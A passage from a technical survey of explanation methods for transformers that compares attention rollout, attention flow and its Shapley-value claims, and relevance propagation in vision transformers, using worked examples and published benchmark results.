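In the last layer, rollout correlates with blank-out far better than raw attention does (0.71 versus 0.29), but only slightly better with gradients (0.54 versus 0.46). These correlations vary a lot between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.24 to 0.39. Abnar and Zuidema consider flow the more reliable of their two methods, although in the last layer it outperforms rollout only on gradients.

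On this model, raw attention in the first layer does almost as well as rollout over all six layers (0.69 versus 0.71 on blank-out). This fits the idea that mixing is the problem, because positions in the first layer still contain only their own tokens. Applying rollout to the first layer alone lowers the result from 0.69 to 0.32. The identity matrix changes the token order there only by raising [CLS], so the comparison apparently counts [CLS] as one of the tokens.

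The results were much weaker on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. On 100 sentences from film reviews, the last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with standard deviations of about 0.2. All three are therefore poor guides to this model's gradients. They also looked at how BERT resolves a hidden pronoun in two sentences. Rollout matched the model's prediction in one sentence, and flow matched it in both. The paper's strong evidence for rollout therefore comes from one small model and one grammatical task.

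### From sentences to images

Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied rollout to images in the paper that introduced the vision transformer. They used ViT-Large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, averaged the weights over the heads and multiplied the matrices of all the layers. They don't mention the identity matrix in their brief description. Without it, the [CLS] row in the two-layer example would be (0, 0.16, 0.84), and b would outweigh a by more than five to one instead of only slightly.

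Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed rollout maps for a number of photographs and concluded that their Vision Transformer attends to regions relevant to the class. They did not measure whether the predictions depended on those regions. Chefer and colleagues ran such tests soon afterwards, with rollout as one of the baselines.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies rollout, with the identity matrix, to a ViT and argues that it is closer to how the network routes information than gradient-based methods are. This is a fair point, since information from a patch can reach [CLS] only through attention. But rollout shows where information could have come from, and the classifier doesn't necessarily use all of it.

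### How well the assumptions hold

Rollout assumes that half of each layer's output comes from attention and half from the layer's input, carried forward by the residual connection. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of the attention block's output comes from other tokens in BERT-type models. Combining the attention weights with an equal residual gave a share of 48 to 49%. When the measurement also included the value vectors and layer normalisation, the share was only about 16 to 19% on average. It also varied with model size, from 37% in BERT-tiny to 15% in BERT-large, so no single constant would be accurate for all the models.

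This is enough to change the ranking in the two-layer example. With a weight of 0.2 on attention and 0.8 on the residual, the [CLS] row becomes (0.67, 0.20, 0.13), so a is ahead again. The order flips once the weight on attention falls below about 0.47.

*GlobEnc* (2022), which also studies text models, found that including a fixed residual, though a rough correction, gave a higher correlation with other importance scores than leaving the residual out. Measuring the actual ratio for each token raised the correlation much further.

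Rollout writes the attention step as $V + WV$, which leaves out the matrices that turn token vectors into values and merge the heads. Chefer and colleagues point out that attention weights come from the queries and keys alone, which are only part of what a head computes. Rollout therefore misses cases like [SEP] in BERT, which receives high attention weights but has short value vectors. If b's value vectors in the two-layer example were close to zero, almost nothing from b would reach [CLS], but rollout would still rank b first.

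Abnar and Zuidema explicitly assume that tokens combine linearly according to the attention weights. This is true of the attention step if the weights are fixed, but not of the feed-forward network that follows, which can amplify one token's contribution and suppress another's. The weights aren't fixed either, because changing a patch changes its queries and keys, and with them the attention in later layers.

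**Averaged heads.** Rollout averages the heads in each layer before multiplying the layers together, which is the same as averaging over every possible sequence of heads, one from each layer. ViT-Base has $12^{12}$ such sequences, about nine trillion, and rollout gives them all equal weight, whether or not the network passes anything useful along them. *GMAR* (2025) criticises this for diluting the heads that matter. Abnar and Zuidema describe a way to study a single head by multiplying its attention matrix by the ordinary rollout of the layers below, but the heads in those lower layers are still averaged.

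Attention weights are never negative, so rollout cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples, a sentence begins "the article on" and later contains "systems". The model correctly predicted a singular verb, and rollout gave high weights to both nouns, even though "article" supports a singular verb and "systems" supports a plural one. Rollout is also class-agnostic, like raw attention.

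### Common variants

Many people who use rollout on images use a modified version. Gildenblat's 2020 package, *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, lets the user merge the heads by taking the mean, minimum or maximum of their weights. The minimum keeps only connections that all the heads share, while the maximum keeps any connection that at least one head makes strongly. The package can also zero out a chosen fraction of the weakest weights in each layer before multiplying. Its documentation recommends either the minimum or the maximum combined with discarding weak weights, because these seem to work better in practice, and gives example images.

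Discarding small weights gives crisper maps, but not necessarily more accurate ones. In the two-layer example, suppose one sets the weights of 0.2 to zero, except for the weight of [CLS] on itself, and rescales the rows to sum to 1. The [CLS] row becomes (0.33, 0.36, 0.31), so a overtakes b, because the discarded weights had contributed to b's lead.

Users choose different settings, some of which discard most of the weights. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) discarded 80% of them, and an example in the package's documentation discards 90%. Two rollout maps of the same model and image may therefore differ because of the settings alone.

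Gildenblat's package also has a class-specific version, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient with respect to the chosen class score and averages the products over the heads, masking out negative values. Abnar and Zuidema had suggested adjusting the weights with gradients as future work, and Chefer and her co-authors developed the idea much further. GMAR also uses gradients, but to weight the heads. *There is More to Attention* (2025) avoids the averaging problem by keeping the heads separate.

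In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first tokens receive more attention simply because more positions can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the start of the input and recommend normalising to correct for it. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) adapts rollout to language models that take video input. It adds a normalisation designed for visual tokens and gives more weight to heads that attend strongly to them.

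Rollout has uses besides explanation. *SWAM* (2026) speeds up a small ViT by merging patches in three stages, from 196 to 100, and uses rollout scores to train the component that predicts which patches are important in the first stage. For this purpose, the scores only need to be good enough to identify patches that can be merged safely.

### What repeated multiplication does to the map

Multiplying many layers together causes a separate problem, even if every assumption about a single layer is acceptable. Each multiplication replaces rows with weighted averages of other rows, so the rows tend to become more alike. If the first layer of the example is repeated 12 times, the [CLS] row becomes (0.002, 0.009, 0.989) and the row for a becomes (0, 0.002, 0.998). Both rows now put nearly all their weight on b, and the difference between what [CLS] and a originally attended to has almost disappeared.

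Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analysed this effect mathematically. They measure it with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the total difference between the two most dissimilar rows:

$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

The coefficient is 1 if two of the rows have no overlap and 0 if all rows are identical. In the 12-layer example it is 0.011. Biccari and colleagues prove that when the coefficient is small, every row is close to the average row. The map for [CLS] is then nearly the same as the map for any other token.

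They trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, and averaged the rollout matrices over the test data. The table compares some of their results with what would happen if the coefficient halved in each layer.

| Layers | 3 | 5 | 11 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured coefficient | 0.17 | 0.047 | 0.00076 | 0.0000015 |
| Halving in each layer | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.00049 | 0.00000095 |

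The formula explains the close match. If all tokens in a layer had the same attention weights, their rows in $A$ would differ only through the term $0.5\,I$, and each layer would halve the differences. The collapse in these models is therefore fast largely because rollout assumes a residual weight of 0.5. With a residual weight of 0.8 and identical attention weights, 20 layers would still leave a coefficient of 0.012, roughly 8,000 times the measured value.

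The models explained about 69 to 70% of the variation in age at every depth, so the collapse of the rollout matrix did not indicate that the deeper models performed worse.

A collapsed rollout matrix can still produce an uneven map. The shared row was more uneven in trained models than in randomly initialised ones, so some inputs stood out. The full rollout rankings had almost no correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance, although the two methods shared between half and three quarters of their top six variables on average. Biccari and colleagues explicitly do not treat rollout as a faithful explanation of the prediction.

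Their models used tables of numbers, but the effect also occurs with images. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, measured it on 512 photographs with DINOv2. The coefficient was 0.093 and 0.075 for the two 12-layer versions and 0.0022 for the 24-layer version. These values mean it shrinks by roughly a fifth per layer, which is much slower than halving, but after 24 layers the rows differ little.

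Rola also examined the bound that Biccari and colleagues use to estimate the coefficient one layer at a time. For DINOv2's patches, the single-layer estimate was exact in 24,566 of 24,576 cases. But the product of these estimates over all the layers, averaged over the images, was five to thirty times too high. So the collapse is considerably stronger than one would expect from looking at the layers separately. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) finds a similar trend in products of attention matrices sampled from trained transformers, and explains that residual connections slow it.

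The patch vectors in the 24-layer DINOv2 stay distinct enough to be used for outlining objects and estimating depth. If rollout described the whole network, they would end up almost identical. Rola concludes that whatever keeps them distinct must be in the parts that rollout leaves out or simplifies: the value matrices, the feed-forward networks, normalisation, and the residual connections, which DINOv2 weights with learned factors instead of a fixed 0.5.

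## Attention flow

Attention flow, the second method in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, uses the same adjusted matrices $A$ as rollout but treats each weight as the capacity of a connection. A weight of 0.4 means that at most 0.4 units can pass through the connection, whereas in rollout it means that 40% of the information at a node comes through it.

### Maximum flow on an attention graph

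A flow network is a directed graph in which every edge from a node $u$ to a node $v$ has a capacity $c_{uv} \ge 0$. One node is the source and another is the sink. A flow assigns an amount $f_{uv}$ to each edge under two conditions:

$$0 \le f_{uv} \le c_{uv}, \qquad \sum_u f_{uv} = \sum_w f_{vw}\ \text{ for every } v \text{ except the source and the sink}$$

The first condition keeps the flow on each edge within that edge's capacity. The second, flow conservation, requires everything that enters a node to leave it. The maximum flow is the largest total that can get from the source to the sink. By a classic theorem, it equals the smallest total capacity of any set of edges whose removal disconnects the source from the sink.

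Abnar and Zuidema build a flow network with one node for each input token and one for each token after every layer. The edge from token $i$ after layer $l$ to token $j$ one layer below has capacity $A^{(l)}_{ij}$. For a classifier, the source is the final [CLS] vector and the sink is one input token. The maximum flow from source to sink is that token's score, and each token requires a separate calculation.

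Attention weights do not satisfy flow conservation on their own. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) points out that the weights a token assigns to others sum to 1, but the total weight it receives is not fixed. A maximum-flow algorithm satisfies conservation by leaving some capacity unused.

Rollout multiplies the weights along a path, so a path of 12 edges, each with a weight of 0.5, contributes only about 0.0002. In attention flow, the smallest weight on a path limits how much it can carry, so the same path can carry 0.5. The limits of different paths can't always be added, because paths that share an edge must share its capacity.

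### The two-layer example again

In the network from the rollout section, the final [CLS] has capacities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the middle positions [CLS], a and b. The paths to the two input tokens have these limits:

| Path from the final [CLS] | To input a | To input b |
|---|---|---|
| Through [CLS] | min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2 | min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2 |
| Through a | min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4 | min(0.4, 0.4) = 0.4 |
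| Through b | min(0.1, 0) = 0 | min(0.1, 1) = 0.1 |
| Maximum flow | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The maximum flow to the input [CLS] is 0.5, so the three scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Rollout gave 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36, which is the same order.

Adding the path limits works here only because, with two layers, no two paths to the same token share an edge. Suppose there were a third layer on top, and its [CLS] reached b only through an edge of capacity 0.5 to the old [CLS]. The three paths to b would still have limits of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, but they would all share the new edge, so the maximum flow would drop from 0.7 to 0.5.

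The scores of different tokens also overlap. If a and b are both connected to a common sink, the maximum flow is 0.9: 0.4 through the middle [CLS], 0.4 through a, and 0.1 through b. The separate flows add up to 1.3. The 0.4 difference is the capacity of the edge from the final [CLS] to position a, which both separate calculations use in full. A flow score is therefore the most a token could supply if no other token used the capacity, not a share of a total. On an image, adding the scores of the patches that cover a dog would overstate how much flow the dog as a whole can supply.

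Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, notes that maximum flow measures how much could be routed, not how much arrives. He also notes that capacities cannot be negative, while the contributions of a neural network's parts to an output can be. In the 18 language models he studied, the contributions against the predicted word were typically about seven times the net contribution in its favour. A flow network cannot represent this cancellation.

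Abnar and Zuidema observe that attention flow spreads its scores over a set of important tokens without distinguishing sharply between them, while rollout is more focused. They consider flow's looseness an advantage, since both methods rest on simplifying assumptions and rollout's strictness doesn't make it more accurate.

### The cost

Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity as $O(d\,n^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2n^4)$ for flow, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. For ViT-Base, with 12 layers and 197 tokens, that is about 466,000 steps for rollout and 217 billion for flow. These figures leave out constant factors, so they are only a rough guide to running time. At a billion steps per second, flow would take about three and a half minutes per image, or about four months for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet.

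Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments for computational reasons, describing it in their 2021 paper as too slow for large-scale evaluations. Their image comparisons therefore include rollout but provide no evidence about flow.

In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) needed about 73 seconds to compute flow scores for all the tokens of a typical question-answering prompt, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for rollout. Their prompts had at most 307 tokens, so they were roughly the size of a ViT's input. *FlowPrune* speeds up the calculation by pruning the flow network.

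### The dispute over Shapley values

Part of flow's appeal is a claim that its scores are Shapley values, a solution from game theory to the problem of dividing a joint payoff fairly. Here the players are tokens. A coalition $S$ is any set of them, and a payoff function $v(S)$ measures what the coalition achieves, for example the model's confidence when it receives only those tokens. Imagine adding the $n$ players one at a time and recording how much the payoff rises when player $i$ joins. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

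$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\big]$$

where $P_i^R$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in order $R$.

The Shapley value is the only division of a group's payoff among its players that satisfies four axioms. The players' values must add up to the payoff of the full group (efficiency). Two players who add the same amount to every coalition must get the same value (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything must get zero (null player). When two games are added together, each player's value in the combined game must equal the sum of their values in the two games (additivity).

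These properties avoid a weakness of leaving out one token at a time. If two tokens carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, removing either changes nothing, so both score zero. By contrast, their Shapley values are equal and positive. Shapley values are difficult to compute exactly because the 196 patches of a ViT form $2^{196}$ coalitions, or about $10^{59}$. Getting exact values from a single maximum-flow calculation would therefore be very useful.

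*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) argues that attention flow provides Shapley value explanations. It first proves that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values for any game, except in degenerate cases. Shapley values must sum to the game's payoff (the efficiency property), so the payoff would have to be the total of the attention weights. Each token that attends to others has weights that sum to 1, so it would add exactly 1 to any coalition. All such tokens would therefore have the same Shapley value, however much attention they received.

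For attention flow, their proof takes all the players from one layer and runs the maximum-flow algorithm once on the whole graph. The payoff of a coalition is the part of this flow that passes through its members. Tokens in the same layer have no edges between them. Blocking token $i$ therefore removes its own outflow, $|f_o(i)|$, and, the argument goes, leaves the others' outflow unchanged. This gives

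$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = |f_o(i)| \quad \text{for every coalition } S \text{ without } i$$

The rise is the same in every order, so the average is also $|f_o(i)|$.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. In their example, two tokens each have an edge of capacity 0.5 to a third node, whose only onward edge also has capacity 0.5. Either token alone can send 0.5, but together they can send only 0.5 in total.

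The two-layer network has the same problem. Alone, b supplies 0.7, but adding it to a coalition that already contains a raises the maximum flow by only 0.3, from 0.6 to 0.9. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.5 for b and 0.4 for a, which add up to 0.9 and differ from the separate flows of 0.7 and 0.6.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky avoid the competition by never recalculating the flow for a smaller coalition. Their equation holds for a fixed flow, but the result depends on which maximum flow the algorithm returns. In the example, the 0.4 units that reach position a in the middle can go to input a, to input b, or be split between them. The total is always 0.9, but b's share can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. In the example from Metzger and colleagues, the algorithm could give all 0.5 units to one of two identical tokens, which they point out may violate symmetry.

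The fixed-flow argument establishes little, because it applies equally to rollout. If all the input tokens are sinks, at most 1 unit can leave the final [CLS]. Rollout sends exactly 1 unit without exceeding any capacity, so it is a maximum flow. The same proof would therefore make rollout scores Shapley values, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say they cannot be. They also describe the total flow as reflecting the model's confidence, but with [CLS] as the only source, the total is 1 for every image, however confident the model is.

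### One flow per token

Metzger and colleagues instead run a separate maximum-flow calculation for each input token and define a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' results. Each token then adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is its own maximum flow. They call this correspondence trivial, and it is, because any set of scores can be made into Shapley values by defining each coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' scores. In the example, the coalition of a and b gets a payoff of 1.3 even though the network can carry only 0.9 to them. The scores satisfy the Shapley axioms, but this adds no evidence that they explain the model.

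The more useful part of their paper is a precise construction for different kinds of transformers. For a model with an encoder and a decoder, they connect the encoder's final nodes to every decoder layer and use the attention between the two as capacities. DETR has an encoder and a decoder, but they tested translation and logic models instead. To save time, they suggest skipping or averaging layers and merging neighbouring tokens.

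Some of their examples look convincing. They trained a transformer to find truth values that satisfy logical formulas such as "b or (a and not a)", where a is irrelevant, and the parts containing a had much lower flow than b. The results were less favourable for a sentiment classifier, which rated "John is a good killer" as negative with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiley raised the probability of a positive rating from 0.01 to 0.59, but the flow scores still ranked "killer" as the most important word. When they examined the attention heads separately, they found some with a flow of 1.0 to the smiley, so averaging the heads had hidden the token that changed the rating.

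### Flow in models that generate text

In models that generate text, flow shares rollout's bias towards early tokens. The last position predicts the next word, and earlier tokens have more routes to it because their flow can pass through any of the tokens in between. Jin and colleagues prove that if every edge has the same capacity $c$ and there are at least two layers, the maximum flow from position $s$ to the last position $t$ is $c(t-s+1)$. A token 100 positions before the last one therefore scores 101 times as high as the last one, whatever the two tokens are.

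Metzger and colleagues recognised the bias and wanted all tokens to have the same score when the capacities are equal. They divided each flow by a correction factor, but their printed formula for it simplifies to the same number for every input token, so it cannot change the ranking. In the language models GPT-2 and DialoGPT, they found that the first token contributed the most whatever the input.

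Jin and colleagues tested uncorrected flow on four newer models by replacing one token at a time and measuring the effect on the answer. In the three Qwen3 models, flow ranked the tested tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Its average rank correlation with the effects of replacement ranged from −0.50 to 0.14 across four task types.

The proposed explanation is a bottleneck in the last layer. A token at position $s$ can reach the answer only through the last-layer edges from positions $s$ through $t$, so its flow cannot exceed the sum of their capacities. This limit can never rise from one token to the next. For example, if four tokens have capacities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, in order, their limits are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. In one of the Qwen3 models, the measured flow equalled this limit exactly, so the scores were running totals of last-layer attention and the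 lower layers had no effect on them.

Jin and colleagues propose scoring each token by only its best path, the one with the lowest total resistance, where each edge has a resistance of $1/c$. The path can change layers, and many weak alternative paths don't raise the token's score. This score reached correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with the replacement effects. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and gave one-token answers, so longer outputs remain untested. The position bias comes from the one-way attention of decoders, so it does not carry over directly to a ViT, where every patch can attend to every other.

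### Generalized Attention Flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, address two weaknesses of the original method: its scores ignore the predicted class, and a single flow for all tokens is not unique. They compare three kinds of capacity, each averaged over the heads of a layer:

$$\text{AF: } \mathbb{E}_h[A], \qquad \text{GF: } \mathbb{E}_h[(\nabla A)^+], \qquad \text{AGF: } \mathbb{E}_h[(A \odot \nabla A)^+]$$

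In these formulas, $A$ is the attention weights before any residual is added, and $\nabla A$ is the gradient of the model's chosen output with respect to them. The symbol $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication, and the plus sign means that negative values are replaced with zero. AF is close to the original method, while GF and AGF are class-specific. None of the three includes the residual connection.

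They connect a common source to all the final tokens and a common sink to all the input tokens, then solve for one flow. To show that the solution is not unique, they built each network in both directions. The maximum flow was the same in both directions, but the token scores differed for every sentence they tried. They conclude that the scores Ethayarajh and Jurafsky defined cannot be Shapley values, which are unique for a given game.

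Their remedy is a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the flow on an edge approaches either zero or the edge's capacity $u_e$:

$$-\mu \sum_e \big[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\big]$$

The penalty makes the problem strictly convex, so it has exactly one solution, and a small $\mu$ keeps it close to the maximum. In the two-layer example, with a and b as the only sinks, the solution approaches about 0.43 for a and 0.47 for b as $\mu$ shrinks. This settles which flow to use but does not resolve the objection about competition, because the values still differ from the 0.4 and 0.5 obtained by recalculating the flow for each coalition. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht use the same argument as before, with one flow fixed in advance, to prove that their scores are Shapley values.

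They ran positive perturbation tests on five text datasets, masking 10 to 90% of the tokens. The table gives the average drop in the probability of the predicted class, so higher is better.

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| AF | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
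| GF | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| AGF | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

AF beat raw attention and rollout on every collection except IMDB, where it was the worst of the three. AGF was the best method on all but Yelp, with a large lead on IMDB and very small ones on Amazon and AG News. It also did best on the same four collections when Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the lowest-scoring tokens first. They suggest that slang and typing errors explain the result on Yelp, but they did not test this.

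The advantage is less clear on another measure in the same paper, the classifier's F1 score after the highest-scoring tokens are masked. A lower score is better, and AGF did not have the lowest score on any of the five collections.

The experiments also do not show whether maximum flow is responsible for AGF's gains. AGF beats AF in every comparison, and the two differ only in their capacities, so the gradients clearly help. Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method uses the same products of weights and gradients but combines the layers by matrix multiplication, which takes much less computation. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht did not compare AGF with it.

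## Relevance propagation through a vision transformer

Attention rollout and attention flow start from attention weights, which are the same for every class. Relevance propagation starts from the score of one class and divides it among the parts of the network that produced it, layer by layer, until every input has a share. Researchers developed the approach for older image classifiers, and some of its rules fail on a transformer. In their first paper, Chefer and colleagues fixed these rules and combined the result with gradients. They later called the method Transformer attribution.

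### Sharing out a score

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to write a classifier's score as a sum with one term per pixel. A positive term would mean evidence for the class and a negative term evidence against it. Their method, LRP for short, works backward one layer at a time. The output unit's relevance is the class score $f(x)$. That unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, these divide theirs in turn, and the process ends at the pixels. The total must stay the same in every layer, a requirement called conservation:

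$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to contributions. If unit $i$ has the value $x_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, it contributes $x_iw_{ij}$ to that unit and receives

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

A unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it. This relevance is divided among the unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 5 and its three inputs contribute 6, 3 and −4. The contributions add up to 5, so the inputs receive 6, 3 and −4. If the unit's relevance were 10, they would receive 12, 6 and −8.

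In one of the first demonstrations, Bach and colleagues used a classifier trained to detect polygons in pictures that also contained circles. Pixels near polygons had positive relevance, those near circles had weakly negative relevance, and those in the empty background had relevance close to zero.

Conservation alone guarantees very little. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and they warn that some of these rules make no sense. For example, a rule could divide the 5 units in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The inputs would then receive 2.31, 1.15 and 1.54, which add up to 5, but the third input would be counted as evidence for the class when it was evidence against it.

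The proportional rule can also produce very large values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 6, 3 and −8.9, they add up to only 0.1, and a relevance of 5 is split into 300, 150 and −445, which still total 5. Bach and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first adds a small number to the denominator. Adding 0.1 halves the three values, but it also halves the total relevance. The second treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives each group a chosen weight. If the positive group gets all the weight, the inputs receive 3.33, 1.67 and 0, and no input can receive more than the original 5.

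### One Taylor expansion per neuron

Choosing among these rules was mostly a matter of trial and error. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to derive them from a standard tool of calculus, the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its slope there. They choose a root point $\tilde x$, an input for which the score is zero, and define the relevance of pixel $p$ as

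$$R_p = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{x=\tilde x}\,(x_p - \tilde x_p)$$

For a classifier that detects buildings, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out. The two images differ only where the building is, so all the relevance falls there. But finding such a point for a deep network requires a slow search that may fail. Deep Taylor Decomposition avoids the search by making a separate, much simpler expansion for every neuron.

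After a ReLU layer, all values are zero or positive, and this calculation leads to the positive-only rule. Take the neuron with contributions of 6, 3 and −4 again, and let its relevance equal its output of 5. To reach a root point, one shrinks the inputs with positive weights by the same proportion until the output is zero. Together they have to lose 5 of their 9 units, so the first contribution drops by 3.33 and the second by 1.67. These losses are the relevances. The third input stays as it was and receives nothing. In general,

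$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\,R_j$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Montavon and colleagues proved for a simple one-layer network that this rule conserves relevance and never makes it negative. They acknowledge that these two properties do not single out a good explanation, since a method that assigns the whole score to the first pixel of every image has both of them.

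The derivation gave LRP a reputation for being theoretically sound, which Sixt and Landgraf (2022) dispute in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They prove that if the root points stay fixed under small changes to the input, the method gives essentially the same result as multiplying the input by its gradient. If the root points may vary with the input, a suitable choice of them can produce any explanation. The expansion is also exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region of the network as the input. In a small network they tested, many samples had root points outside that region.

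They also show that with smooth activation functions in place of ReLU, the repeated expansion involves derivatives of increasing order, up to the number of layers in the network. This matters for transformers in particular because ViT uses GELU, which is smooth. Chefer and colleagues present their method as an application of Deep Taylor Decomposition, but the theory gives it little support beyond suggesting the form of the rules.

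### Different classes, same map

With the positive-only rule, LRP produces nearly the same heatmap for every class, even though it redistributes each class's score separately, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) computed maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph with VGG-16, a convolutional network, and the two maps were practically identical. Maps from this rule also hardly changed when the researchers replaced the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers. That layer determines which class the network predicts, so a map that does not depend on it cannot faithfully explain the prediction.

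The cause is similar to the one that makes rollout matrices collapse. The positive-only rule multiplies the relevance in each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into the same pattern, apart from its scale.

In a toy network with two units per layer, each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other one. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all of it on the second. One layer down, the two explanations are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After four layers they are (0.5008, 0.4992) and (0.4992, 0.5008), so their heatmaps would look the same.

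Sixt and colleagues conclude that avoiding this convergence requires negative relevance. Some researchers had instead subtracted the maps of the other classes from the map of the chosen class. Chefer and colleagues wanted a method to separate the classes without this extra step.

### Ranking the heads of a translation model

Before anyone used LRP to make heatmaps for a ViT, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used it to find out which attention heads matter in a translation model whose encoder had six layers of eight heads. They started from the score of the word that the model ranked highest and passed relevance back only as far as the heads. A head's relevance was the sum of its neurons' relevance as a share of its layer's total, averaged over all the words generated for a set of test sentences. This gave one number per head but did not show which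 input words mattered.

In every layer, a few heads were far more relevant than the rest, and many of these had a recognisable function. Some put their highest weight on the neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Others linked words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. One head in the first layer pointed to the rarest word in the sentence. LRP ranked this head highest in its layer even though its attention was usually spread over several words, so ranking heads by how sharply they focus would have missed it.

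Voita and colleagues then tested the importance of the heads by removing them. They gave each head a gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. On English–Russian news translation, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 from the full model's score of about 30. On film subtitles, a model with four encoder heads scored within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. Heads with clear positional or grammatical functions tended to be removed last, which broadly supports the LRP ranking. This evidence is stronger than the support for most heatmaps because it comes from changing the model and measuring the result.

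Chefer and colleagues turned the LRP ranking into a baseline for images that they call partial LRP. It passes relevance back only to the last attention layer and uses the relevance of that layer's attention weights as the heatmap.

### Negative values from GELU

Transformer attribution propagates relevance through all the blocks. It starts with a relevance of 1 for the class being explained and 0 for every other class, so the total relevance is 1 instead of the class score.

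The first repair concerns the linear layers. The positive-only rule for ReLU networks keeps a contribution only if the unit's value and the weight are both positive. GELU can produce slightly negative values, down to about −0.17, and a negative value multiplied by a negative weight raises the next unit's input. The old rule would discard this contribution. Chefer and colleagues therefore look at the sign of the product:

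$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_iw_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'}(x_{i'}w_{i'j})^+}\,R_j$$

Suppose three units have values 2, −0.1 and 1, and weights 0.5, −2 and −0.5. They contribute 1, 0.2 and −0.5. The old rule would give all the relevance to the first unit, while the new rule gives 83% to the first and 17% to the second.

This change makes the rule usable with GELU, but the rule still discards every negative contribution in the linear layers, so it doesn't prevent the maps for different classes from becoming alike.

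### Why products and sums cause trouble

A linear layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, so all the relevance goes to the input. Transformers also contain two operations that combine two computed quantities: attention multiplies a matrix of weights by a matrix of values, and a residual connection adds a block's input to its output. Relevance has to go to both quantities. If an operation $L$ takes $u$ and $v$, the general rule gives element $u_j$

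$$R^u_j = \sum_i u_j\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial u_j}\,\frac{R_i}{L_i}$$

and treats $v$ in the same way.

For products, this rule counts relevance twice. In the toy image with two patches, [CLS] gives the first patch, whose value is 4, a weight of 0.24, so the patch contributes 0.96 to the output. Doubling either the weight or the value would double that contribution, so the rule assigns the full relevance of the 0.96 to each. Chefer and colleagues prove that a matrix multiplication always doubles the total relevance under this rule. If all the relevance passed through attention, even one doubling in each of ViT-Base's 12 blocks would turn a total of 1 into 4,096.

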